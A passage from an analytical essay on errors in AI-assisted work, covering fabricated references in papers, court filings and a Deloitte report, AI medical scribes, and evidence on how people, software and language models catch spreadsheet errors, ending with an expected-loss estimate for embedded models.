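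People can also remove the visible part of an error and leave the rest. In the American case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a party deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill. A scan of the revised filing for invented cases would have found none.

### Two large scans of scientific papers

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes how Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues scanned 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Their program looked up each reference's identifier, a code that points to one paper, and compared that paper's official record with the reference. If the two didn't match, it searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated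 only if none of them had it.

The program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references checked. About 1 in 2,828 papers from 2023 had at least one, compared with 1 in 458 from 2025 and 1 in 277 from early 2026. About 9% of the references the program classified as fabricated were probably false alarms. The team didn't measure how many fabrications the program missed, and it excluded references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology points out. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the program could catch it only if the reference included another paper's identifier.

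Zhao and colleagues instead looked up the titles of 111 million references in papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team also used. Some real references have no match because the program misreads the title or the source is obscure, so they measured the share without a match before language models became popular and attributed any later increase to hallucination. For example, if 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.3% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.3% of the 2025 references were invented, without knowing which ones.

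By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv were invented, compared with 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences. If the trend continued until December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

The two scans' estimates differ by a factor of about twenty. Topaz found 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers in late 2025. His papers had an average of about 39 checked references, so that is about 0.013% of references, compared with Zhao's 0.27%. Topaz's figure is probably too low because of the references he excluded. Zhao's would be too high if something other than hallucination, such as delays in adding new papers to the databases, had made references harder to match after 2022. But the increase in unmatched references was larger in papers that showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, so hallucination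 probably explains a large part of the increase.

Both teams found the steepest rise from mid-2024. A medical paper typically comes out 100 to 200 days after submission, so the papers from early 2026 don't contradict the later fall in court cases, and the scans can't yet show whether researchers' newest drafts have improved.

### False alarms

Programs that look for invented references also flag many real ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes a severe case. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research led nowhere. In November, he replaced that figure with 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references.

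His first program read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made real identifiers look fake. It flagged 939 genuine citations and missed all 13 fabricated ones. For the new version, he used the surveys' source files and checked the doubtful references with the help of an AI assistant. Nine of the 13 combined parts of real papers with invented details. Two of these had the correct identifier for the paper they garbled, so a program that only checked whether the identifier worked would have passed them.

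Other researchers also had to discard most of what their programs flagged. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, scanned 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on teaching computing.

| Source | Flagged for checking | Confirmed as invented |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 papers (10%) |
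| *Testing Our Foundations* | 464 references | 30 references (6%) |
| İlter, corrected version | 326 references | 13 references (4%) |

The confirmed numbers are more likely too low than too high, because the checkers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The share of papers in which Sakai and colleagues confirmed invented references rose from 0.28% for 2024 to 2.59% for 2025.

### How the references get through

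Most affected papers have only one or two invented references, according to Topaz's team. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern. On arXiv, the share of papers with no match for up to a tenth of their references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half rose by only 0.1 points. İlter found the opposite, with 11 of 13 fabricated references in just two papers, but 13 is a very small number compared with the larger scans. A reviewer who checks a few references in a typical affected paper will therefore probably miss the invented ones.

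Expert reviewers have missed invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 of them, found in 53 of the 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that a detection company had scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 biology papers from bioRxiv to the journals that published them, and 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

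Invented references can enter a paper even when its author starts with real sources. Retraction Watch interviewed a psychologist who had kept her sources in a reference manager but used AI, among other tools, on her drafts. She said each round of refinement had introduced invented references, and that she had then accidentally submitted the wrong draft. Laban's experiment suggests that repeated edits could introduce errors into other kinds of text too.

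Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers when Topaz's team checked in February 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want journals to retract every paper with an invented reference because authors are responsible for everything they sign. Topaz would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on the invented reference, and thinks a correction may be enough for one or two incidental references.

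Topaz's approach seems fairer to authors, but it requires somebody to judge each reference's importance. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, criticised the audit because its scan didn't do this. An invented source for a drug's dose could hurt a patient, while one for the claim that cancer is common would make no difference. The count of 4,046 includes both kinds equally, so it doesn't measure harm.

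### The Deloitte report

In July 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte completed a A$440,000 report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Accounting Times reported that Chris Rudge, a welfare researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited his colleagues with work they hadn't done. In an enquiry to the department, a journalist listed one example, a book about the welfare agency Centrelink, supposedly by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, that Rudge had never heard of.

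According to a letter from the Department of Finance, Deloitte's report was dated 4 July, and the *Australian Financial Review* published academics' concerns about it on 22 August. A corrected version appeared six weeks later. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes. The original had also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. According to BusinessNow.mt, the new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o. The firm agreed to refund part of its fee.

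The department said that the recommendations hadn't changed, so the errors may not have mattered to them. But Rudge pointed out that Deloitte had sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim hadn't rested on any particular source.

This single report can't give an error rate, and nobody has checked a random sample of consultants' work. The errors came to light because someone who knew the supposed authors happened to read the report. If the tool had misdescribed a real book, Rudge might not have noticed.

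### Notes about patients and clients

Doctors and social workers increasingly use AI scribes, programs that listen to a conversation and draft the record. These records are private, so outsiders can't scan them, and there is usually no index for looking up what a patient said.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had clinicians compare 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of mock consultations. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained something that wasn't in the transcript, or about one sentence for every two or three notes. The clinicians rated 44% of these errors as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The model also left out 3.45% of the content it was meant to summarise.

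These were unedited drafts, written under a range of settings the researchers were testing. A doctor who reads the draft straight after the appointment should catch some of the errors, but the study doesn't show how many would remain in the finished record.

Doctors also make mistakes in the notes they write themselves. In a 2017 survey by Bell and colleagues, 21% of 22,889 American patients who had read their doctors' notes reported a mistake, and about two in five of those considered it serious. The surveys and the sentence checks measure very different things, so we can't use them to tell whether scribes are better or worse than doctors.

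The evidence from social care comes only from interviews. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reported in February 2026 that some social workers had found serious errors in AI-written records, including a false indication that a client had suicidal thoughts. They caught these errors because they had been present at the conversations. A colleague who takes over the case a year later would have only the record, particularly if the tool had deleted the recording to protect the client's privacy.

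### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

An error can also spread from a document into a model and back into other documents. For example, "vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. The phrase seems to come from old two-column papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, including one from 1959. The software that digitised them read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next.

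Decades later, the phrase appeared in papers that Iranian scientists published in 2017 and 2019. This was probably a separate mistake, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. A translator or a translation program could easily have confused them.

In 2025 Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology tested whether language models had learned the phrase. They gave models passages from the original papers and asked them to continue the text. GPT-2 and BERT, two early models, didn't produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the models most likely picked it up from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use for training.

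By then Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. Some authors may have got it from a model, but the two Iranian papers came out before ChatGPT existed, and other authors could have copied it or made the same translation mistake. The experiment shows that models could spread the error, but not how many of the 22 papers got it from one. Publishers retracted one paper and corrected another, but that doesn't remove the phrase from a model that has already learned it.

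The phrase was easy to trace because it is nonsense that almost nobody would write on purpose. If the software had joined two columns into a sensible but false statement, nobody could have searched for it, and authors would have had less reason to remove it.

Invented references spread in a similar way. HealthDay reported that 18 of the 30 references in one article Topaz audited were fake, and Topaz said other papers were already citing some of them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of untraceable works that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them. These listings make later scans less reliable. Zhao and colleagues' program accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented paper would pass if enough people copied the reference.

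### Would people have made fewer errors?

People working without AI probably invent far fewer references. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* suggests that people do this quite rarely, and its authors know of no reported examples. The low rate in the 2023 papers Topaz examined is consistent with this, since researchers would have written most of them before they had much access to ChatGPT.

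But people make plenty of other mistakes with references. Topaz's team cites systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles. Most of these references presumably pointed to real papers, so a reader could still find the source.

Suppose 10,000 references written without AI contain 2,500 ordinary errors, such as wrong page numbers and misquoted results. If AI tools prevent a tenth of these but add 27 invented references (Zhao's estimate for PubMed Central), the total falls to 2,277. Whether readers would be better off depends on how much worse an invented reference is than an ordinary error. The tenth is a guess, because the scans count invented references but not the ordinary errors that AI might have prevented or added.

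## Which oversight practices reduced errors

In experiments, groups found more spreadsheet errors than people checking alone. This is the best-supported finding about how to reduce errors. Nobody has shown that any practice reduces the losses these errors cause.

Most advice on spreadsheets is supported only by expert recommendation. Stronger evidence would be an experiment showing that a practice reduces errors or, better still, a study of real offices showing that it reduces harm. Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) argues that such advice should have to be "safe and effective", like a medicine. Safety matters because advice can backfire. In an experiment that Aurigemma and Panko describe, students with a grammar checker wrote less grammatical papers than students without one, because they often accepted its bad suggestions.

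### Checking in groups

In Panko's 1999 experiment, students working alone found 63% of the errors seeded in a spreadsheet. They then met in 20 groups of three to inspect it again, and the groups found 83%. Panko reports that the groups found no errors that their members had not already found alone, so the whole gain came from combining the three members' lists. One group also left out an error that a member had found.

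Reviewers may not need to meet to check a spreadsheet as a group. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* combined the results of students who had each corrected a spreadsheet alone, using every possible group of three. On average, a group would have corrected 81% of the errors.

If three people each find 63% of errors and miss the rest independently, all three will miss about 5% (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). Panko's groups should then have found 95%, but they fell short, probably because some errors are hard for everyone. If people find half of the errors 95% of the time and the other half only 31% of the time, one person would find 63% on average and three would find 84%, which is close to Panko's result. Most of the gain would come from the harder half, and Panko also reports that groups gained most on the kinds of error that individuals found hardest.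 At these rates, a group would need six people to find 95%.

Differences in skill alone wouldn't explain the shortfall. If students joined groups at random, a weak checker was as likely as anyone else to have strong partners.

*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) cites a software experiment with a similar pattern. Individuals found 23% of the seeded errors and teams of three found 44%, less than the 54% expected if team members had found errors independently.

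Separate lists also let reviewers estimate how many errors are left. Suppose the charity's manager finds 12 errors in a large workbook and the treasurer finds 10, including six that the manager also found. The treasurer found half of the errors the manager found, so she probably finds about half of all errors, which suggests a total of 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because errors that are hard for both of them to find won't be on either list. Panko points out that auditors of working spreadsheets have not reported separate lists, so nobody can use this method to estimate how many errors they missed.

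### The steps and cost of a code inspection

In a code inspection, a team reads every formula following set rules. Michael Fagan developed the method for software at IBM in the 1970s, and Panko recommends a version for spreadsheets.

An organiser chooses the inspection team and prepares the material. At a first meeting, the spreadsheet's author explains what it is for and how its parts fit together. The inspectors then study it alone, and in many versions of the method they also look for errors. They meet again to go through the formulas and list the errors, without discussing how to fix them. Afterwards the author corrects the errors and somebody checks the corrections. The team also records how long the inspection took and what it found, so that the organisation can improve later inspections.

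The first meeting helps inspectors find errors that aren't visible in the formulas. If the charity's manager had to explain her sheet, she would probably mention that there are twelve buildings, and an inspector could then count the rows in B14's sum.

Inspectors seem to find far more errors when they read slowly. Panko cites software inspections in which teams found errors in 1.6% of lines when they read 50 lines an hour, but in 0.6% at 200 lines an hour. In another set, teams of three found errors in 1.8% of lines and teams of four in 2.8%. If these are records of ordinary inspections, the effects may be smaller than they look, because teams may read faster when the code is simple and has fewer errors.

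For important spreadsheets, Panko recommends spending 25% to 40% of development time on testing. Software companies spend about 20% to 40%, a share that spreadsheet developers typically called crazy. He cites figures showing that several rounds of testing reduce the share of faulty lines in software from 2–5% to 0.1–0.3%. This is good evidence that testing reduces errors in real work, although the testing includes more than inspection and the figures don't measure harm.

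Aurigemma and Panko put a commercial spreadsheet inspection at about 50 hours per person for a team of three to five, or 150 to 250 hours in total. An ordinary file would take much less. The median file in the 50-file Dartmouth audit had 105 or 193 distinct formulas, depending on which program counted them. Three people reading 193 formulas at 100 an hour, once alone and once together, would need about 12 hours in total. Nobody has tested what speed is right for spreadsheets, so it may not be 100 an hour.

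Twelve hours is not long to spend inspecting a model that a company uses to decide how to invest. When three people inspected a telephone company's capital budget in the 1990s, they found errors in 1.2% of its cells. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley*, one of these would have made the result wrong by several hundred million dollars. A later summary by Rittweger and Langan (2010), in *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations*, gives a figure of more than $1 billion. This is about as close as the evidence comes to showing that an inspection prevented harm, but nobody knows what the company would have done with the wrong figure.

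Diffuse harm comes largely from files that nobody would spend 12 hours checking. A second person could read the charity's four formulas in a few minutes, but somebody would have to think to ask them, and they might still miss the range that was too short.

### What found the errors in the Dartmouth audits

Powell and colleagues developed their audit procedure by trying it on more than 100 working spreadsheets and revising it many times. In the final version, auditors first ran two commercial programs, XL Analyst and Spreadsheet Professional. They then wrote down the purpose of each sheet, followed up on what the programs had found, and read every formula they hadn't yet looked at. Finally, they changed some inputs to see whether the results made sense.

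Spreadsheet Professional also draws a map of each sheet, marking every cell as a label, a number, an original formula or a copied one. If someone had typed a number over one of the eleven copied formulas in the charity's forecast, the map would have shown a number among the copies.

| How auditors found the error | Share of the 483 error instances |
|---|---|
| Map of the sheet | 44% |
| Spreadsheet Professional's automatic tests | 34% |
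| Reading the remaining formulas | 18% |
| XL Analyst's automatic tests | 3% |

The order of the steps affects these shares. Auditors looked at the maps before they read the formulas, so the maps' share includes errors that a reader would also have found. The table also omits errors that nobody found. Powell and colleagues believe that software finds errors far more effectively than unaided reading, but they had no group of auditors working without software.

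The automatic tests raised many false alarms. Spreadsheet Professional produced 62,719 flags, of which 90% pointed to cells without errors, and it missed 64% of the cells with errors. Some tests were much more accurate than others. Of 316 flags for formulas that referred to blank cells, 285 (90%) marked a real reference error. An office that used only the most accurate tests would miss more errors, but people might take the warnings seriously.

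The researchers had expected to find many errors by trying different inputs, and at first they planned to do this early in each audit. But in many files it was ineffective or impossible, because they couldn't tell inputs from results. Even a tester who can tell them apart needs to know what the right answer would be. Panko calls this the oracle problem and considers it the most serious obstacle to testing spreadsheets with trial inputs. For most complex spreadsheets, the only way to get the right answer is to build another spreadsheet.

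Trial inputs work better when the tester knows how a result should change. The charity's treasurer could have added £1,000 to the twelfth building's costs and seen that the total stayed at £214,600 instead of rising. Trial inputs are also useful after someone edits a working file, since old inputs should still produce the old results wherever the edit wasn't meant to change them. That would be a sensible check after Copilot changes a workbook, although it only compares the new version with the old one, which may itself be wrong.

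### Why tests of checking software disagree

Aurigemma and Panko tested Excel's built-in error checker and the flags in Spreadsheet Professional on the same 97 natural errors that they had students look for. They told five other students where the errors were and asked whether each tool had flagged them in a way that might help an inspector. With 97 errors, two tools and five students, there were 970 chances to record a useful flag, but only five were recorded, all by the same student. People reading the spreadsheets found 56% of the errors.

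Tests with planted errors went much better for the software.

| Test | Errors | Result for software |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon and O'Hara (2001) | 17 planted in a company's spreadsheet | 84% for the best tool, 27% for the worst |
| Anderson (2004) | 15 planted in an experimental spreadsheet | 27% on average for 11 tools |
| Aurigemma and Panko | 97 natural errors by students | 0.5% of chances for two tools |

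Nixon had planted the errors himself and ran most of the tools, so he knew where to look. But the results probably conflict mainly because the studies used different kinds of errors. The people who planted errors mostly chose ones that such tools are designed to flag. In Anderson's test, the tools caught a number stored as text 82% of the time, compared with 15% for people. Most of the students' natural errors began as a wrong idea, which a program can't detect when the formula carries it out correctly. Aurigemma and Panko also left out the maps, which had found the most errors at Dartmouth.

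The Dartmouth result is harder to reconcile with theirs, because software helped the auditors there find about four-fifths of the errors they identified in files from real organisations. The share is still about 80% without numbers typed into formulas, which software easily detects, so those don't fully explain it. A more likely reason is that the auditors couldn't ask the files' creators what they had meant, so many mistakes in reasoning may have escaped both the software and the auditors.

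Software may still be useful as a second checker because it misses different errors than people do. In Anderson's study, one person found 37% of the errors on average. A rough estimate from his figures for each error is that one person with an average tool would find about 54%, and two people about 55%, if people and tools miss any given error independently. On this estimate, the tool is almost as useful as a second person, provided someone goes through all its false alarms.

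In *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016), Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues showed a planned checking tool to eight auditors at a large accounting firm. Five liked its maps, but only three were positive about its warnings of risky formulas. One auditor said that a sheet the tool marked green "will be correct", but the tool misses errors, so a green sheet may still contain them. The study measured only opinions, and Hermans had founded the company that made the tool.

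### Design, warnings and shared work

There is little evidence that planning a spreadsheet before building it or keeping all the assumptions in one place reduces errors, though many guides recommend both. In an unpublished study, Panko found almost no difference in error rates between spreadsheets with a separate section for assumptions and those without one. He adds that separating the inputs from the formulas may make the formulas harder to check.

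Researchers differ in how they describe the best-known experiments on spreadsheet design, by Diane Janvrin and Joline Morrison. Panko cites Janvrin and Morrison's 1996 paper as an example of how hard it is to achieve a statistically significant reduction in errors. Powell and colleagues cite Janvrin and Morrison's 2000 article as showing that a structured design approach reduced errors. Both descriptions may be fair if the later article had better data, but the benefit is not settled.

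In a 1997 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, people who could see the formulas were no better at finding errors than people who saw only the results.

Warnings did better in the small experiment in which Panko told about half of the students how many earlier students had got the tasks wrong. Seven of the 28 warned students (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the 27 others (7%). If warnings had no effect, the chance of an improvement this large would be about 4% by the paper's own test, or about 8% by an exact test, which is more suitable for such small numbers. A warning takes almost no effort to give, so it is worth trying, but three-quarters of the warned students still made a mistake. People might also stop noticing a warning that appeared every time they opened Excel.

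Building a spreadsheet together may help more than any of these. In Panko's experiment with the microwave-cooker company, 86% of the students working alone made an error, but only four of the 15 groups of three (27%) did. If each group had used its best member's spreadsheet, about 64% of the groups would still have been wrong, so members must have corrected one another's mistakes as they worked. The benefit was smaller in an earlier experiment with a harder version of the task, where 79% of people working alone, 78% of pairs and 64% of groups of four made errors. The groups also used three or four people's time, and neither experiment tested whether those people would have done better by working separately and comparing their answers.

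Some errors are easier to prevent than to find. Users sometimes type a number over a formula because they mistake the cell for an input. The result may be right at first, but the cell no longer updates. Panko cites a survey at an Australian mining company that found this in about 30% of its spreadsheets. Locking the formula cells prevents it, but in the surveys he cites, people had locked them in at most half of the spreadsheets. He also suggests having two people enter important data separately and letting the program highlight any differences, since they will rarely make the same typing mistake.

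These repairs have a clear mechanism, but that doesn't show they reduce errors in use. Geneticists renamed about 27 genes to stop Excel from turning their names into dates, but by mid-2022 the number of affected papers had not visibly fallen. To reduce errors, a repair at the source has to reach old files as well as new ones.

### Rules for companies, governments and banks

After the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act requires executives to assess whether their company's controls over financial reporting are effective, and an outside auditor to review that assessment. The controls have to cover any spreadsheets used for financial reporting.

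*Compliance–Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) reports that concerns about liability under the law led some companies to look up the research on spreadsheet errors. It is less clear that they changed their practices. In May 2005, when many firms were preparing to comply, Panko surveyed about 800 finance professionals during a webcast. Almost 88% said their firm used spreadsheets of material importance in its financial reporting, but only 16% said it tested nearly all of them. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley*, most of those who reported testing meant that someone had looked the spreadsheet over.

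Five years later, Rittweger and Langan surveyed 17 finance professionals in Ireland and interviewed managers at two listed companies. They found that firms had few controls or didn't enforce them. But at one of the listed companies, internal auditors tested a sample of important spreadsheets every quarter to comply with the Act. The law probably increased checking in some places, but none of these studies counted errors before and after it.

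Rules can have little effect if people ignore them. Rittweger and Langan cite a 1992 survey in which managers said staff fully complied with rules or guidelines on auditing finished applications only 10% of the time. If an inspection finds 83% of errors but people inspect only a tenth of spreadsheets, the rule removes about 8% of errors overall.

Britain tightened its rules after the failed rail franchise competition. The Macpherson review of 2013 identified more than 500 government models critical to departments' work, and recommended that each have a named senior official responsible for it. The Aqua Book, published in 2015, set out how officials should check their analysis. In 2022 the National Audit Office found that departments had made uneven progress and still had weaknesses in checking models and dealing with uncertainty. The finding shows how well departments followed good practice,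 but not whether the rules reduced errors. To find that out, auditors would have to inspect similar models from before and after 2013 with the same care.

An independent reviewer can do little if nobody has to act on the findings. In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance that called for people independent of a model's developers to challenge it. JPMorgan's reviewers challenged its value-at-risk model a few months later, but the bank approved the model anyway, and the trading office never finished the automation the reviewers had asked for.

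### A firm with no known errors

In the Dartmouth researchers' study of 25 spreadsheets, a small consulting company had five with no errors. Croll (2008) argues in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* that this wasn't just luck. If about 25% of spreadsheets have no errors, as he assumes, five in a row would be error-free about once in a thousand tries. He infers that the firm must have had a thorough process, probably with several people repeatedly checking every cell.

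Croll is probably right that the firm's result wasn't luck, but nobody observed how the firm worked. The Dartmouth researchers describe highly educated staff and "a culture that demands excellence". The result could be due to careful inspection, skilled authors, simpler tasks or all three. The firm also chose which files to send. If one excellent employee built all five, they are closer to one piece of evidence than five. The case shows that people can produce spreadsheets in which two trained inspectors find nothing wrong, but not how other firms could do the same.

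Croll turns the finding into a test for other organisations, in which an auditor closely inspects five important spreadsheets chosen at random. The organisation passes if none has an error that changes a result. An organisation where 45% of files are free of such errors, as in the other four organisations in the study, would pass only 2% of the time. But a good organisation, where 90% of files are free of them, would still fail 41% of the time. A larger sample would be fairer, and estimating the share of bad files would be more informative than a pass or a fail.

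### Language models as checkers

If language models could find errors cheaply, an office could check every file, including small ones that nobody would inspect by hand. Tests so far suggest a model finds about as many planted errors as one person does, though the results vary widely.

Thorne gave 20 models a spreadsheet about a computer-chip factory with 12 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, Copilot found four, and GPT-4o mini found two. On average, the models found 67% of the errors, slightly more than the 60% found by people checking alone. Many models caught wrong formula references but missed strange numbers in the data, and several overlooked formulas that left out fixed costs. The test dates from June 2025 and used only one spreadsheet, so it is weak evidence of how today's models would rank.

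Finding and repairing errors in larger workbooks is much harder, and was Claude Opus 4.6's weakest category in *SpreadsheetBench 2*. *SpreadsheetBench 2* also reports how several spreadsheet products did when people used them on the benchmark's tasks. The best, Claude for Excel, got only 15.4% of all tasks right, compared with 34.9% for Opus 4.6 in the benchmark's own setup. A checker's score in a laboratory may therefore overstate how well a product would work for an office worker.

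Repairs can also make an error harder to see. *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs* (Singha, Boateng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models fix formulas that show error values such as #REF!. On 618 artificial examples, GPT-4.1 produced the right result 80% of the time. On 59 real problems from an Excel forum, 65% of its repairs ran without an error value, but only 41% produced the right result. So in about a quarter of the real cases, the model replaced an obvious error with a wrong result that looked normal.

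The same researchers used a model to judge whether the artificial examples were sound. Two people who judged a sample agreed with each other at 0.60 and with the model at 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model tended to accept examples whose formulas worked but whose tables made no sense, such as one with the word "Three" in a column of prices.

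In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and people confirmed that 263 (83%) were real, a far higher share than Spreadsheet Professional's 10%. The checker found only 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted, doing best on formulas and worst on cross-references.

*FLAWS* (2025) set a harder task, with 713 planted errors that each undermined one of a paper's main claims. GPT-5 identified the error 39% of the time when it could name ten suspicious passages. Someone using it this way would have to check up to ten passages per paper and would still miss most of the serious errors.

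Newer models probably do better on all of these tests, but better scores on planted errors won't show how well a model checks its own work. Suppose the charity's manager asks Copilot for "this year's repairs", and it uses the calendar year although the charity's year starts in April. If she asks the same model to check the formula, it may well make the same mistake and report no error. Models from different companies also make correlated errors, so checking with a second product may not solve the problem. If two models each miss 40% of errors, both will miss 16% if their misses are independent, but 29% if their misses have a correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues found that correlation for three advanced models on a different task.

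It may help to give the second checker the original request and data without the first formula, so it has to work out its own answer. A person who knows the charity could help more, by noticing that the total covers the wrong months. Combining checks by people and models would work best if they missed different errors, as people and the older tools did in Anderson's experiment. Researchers could test whether they do by giving both the same spreadsheets, containing errors that models had made by accident.

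### Random samples and incident reports

Organisations usually learn about errors through incident reports, which depend on somebody noticing a loss, connecting it to a file and thinking it worth reporting. People often do this when the loss is large but seldom when it is small, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

Suppose a city council's staff use an embedded model to write 10,000 formulas a month, and 1% of them are wrong. If one wrong formula in 500 leads to a report, the council will hear about an error roughly every five months. If a reviewer instead checks 300 randomly chosen formulas a month, about three of them will be wrong. At two minutes each, the checks would take her ten hours. If she recognises only 60% of the errors, as people do in experiments, she will find about two a month, and the council can allow for the ones she misses when it estimates the total.

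A sample with no errors is also informative. If 1% of formulas were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only 5% of the time, so a reviewer who can recognise errors and finds none could be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 error-free formulas, so it takes far more checking to show that a tool is very good than to find out that it is bad.

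Sampling also detects shared faults quickly. If an update made 11% of formulas wrong, as in the bad month described earlier, a sample of only 50 would almost certainly include at least one wrong formula. The reviewer could then check similar requests in other departments before losses grew large enough for anyone to complain.

Sampling is poor at catching rare, expensive errors. If a single wrong formula among 10,000 would cost the council millions, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding it. Incident reports and full inspection are better suited to such errors. The council could also check every formula in its most important files and a random sample of the rest, including small budgets like the charity's.

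## An estimate for embedded language models and the limits of the comparison

By sampling its formulas, the council could estimate how many were wrong. To estimate the harm, it would also need to know how many of the errors people missed, how many of those mattered and what they cost:

expected loss = outputs used × errors per output × share missed × share that matters × loss from each

| Factor | Meaning | Unit |
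|---|---|---|
| Outputs used | Formulas, figures or passages that people put to use | Outputs per month |
| Errors per output | Separate mistakes, counting a copied mistake once | Errors per output |
| Share missed | Errors that nobody corrects before use | Fraction of errors |
| Share that matters | Missed errors that change a result by 10% or more | Fraction of missed errors |
| Loss from each | Average cost of such an error to everyone it affects | Pounds per error |

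The result is in pounds per month. The first factor counts only outputs that people used, so this formula omits the separate factor in the introduction's formula for the chance that people use a wrong result. The 10% cut-off is arbitrary, and the charity's 8% error would fall below it.

### Ten thousand spreadsheet formulas

In the 50-file audit, Powell and colleagues found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition. At the midpoint of 1.3%, 10,000 formula cells from working spreadsheets would include 130 wrong cells. Bradley and McDaid report that each mistake in that audit covered an average of 10.05 cells, so the 130 cells would come from about 13 mistakes. In the later study of 25 files, 60% of errors changed a result and 16% changed it by 10% or more. At those rates, about eight of the 13 mistakes would change a result, about two of them by 10% or more.

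This is only an illustration, because it combines two different samples. The 1.8% also includes typed numbers that gave the right answer, and the later study mostly left those out.

A rough check starting instead from the 0.87% of formulas that gave a wrong result yields 87 wrong cells and about nine mistakes, close to the eight above. The 60% also doesn't depend on the two bad workbooks from the college, where 59% of errors changed a result, compared with 61% in the other files.

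The auditors inspected finished files, whose creators had already corrected some of their errors. The 13 mistakes are the ones people had missed, so this calculation uses 1 as the share missed. People checking alone miss about 40% of errors, but multiplying the 13 by 40% would count the checking twice. The true number of mistakes is probably higher than 13, because auditors miss errors too.

The rate per cell isn't comparable with a language model's error rate per request, because many cells can hold copies of the same formula. *Correctness is not enough* lists six workbooks that its author had reviewed, with a total of 276,413 formula cells but only 1,305 distinct formulas. If someone wrote 200 distinct formulas and copied them to fill 10,000 cells, 13 mistakes would be 0.13% of the cells but 6.5% of the distinct formulas.

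Nobody has measured the average loss from such errors, so the spreadsheet calculation has to stop at two errors that matter.

### Values for an embedded model

Suppose people use 10,000 outputs from an embedded language model in a month. An output is the answer to one request, and if that answer is a formula, any copies of it in other cells count as part of the same output.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
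|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per output | 0.1% (assumed) | 1% (assumed) | 5% (measured in chat) |
| Share missed | 20% (measured in an experiment) | 40% (borrowed from spreadsheets) | 100% (assumed) |
| Share that matters | 5% (assumed) | 16% (borrowed from spreadsheets) | 33% (borrowed from research papers) |
| Loss from each | £10 (assumed) | £100 (assumed) | £1,000 (assumed) |
| **Expected loss** | **£1** | **£640** | **£165,000** |

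The high value for the error rate comes from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.8% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning version contained at least one major incorrect claim. The middle value is lower because newer models make fewer errors and many office requests are simple. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 with web browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five subjects, including finance and tax.

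These measurements are an imperfect guide to spreadsheets. OpenAI used another model to find the errors, and that model can make mistakes. It also looked for incorrect claims, so it could miss omissions. Omissions caused several of the failures that Garre and colleagues describe in GDP.xlsx, where the best model failed 62% of its attempts. If one office request in 20 were as hard as those tasks, these hard requests alone would produce about three wrong outputs in every hundred.

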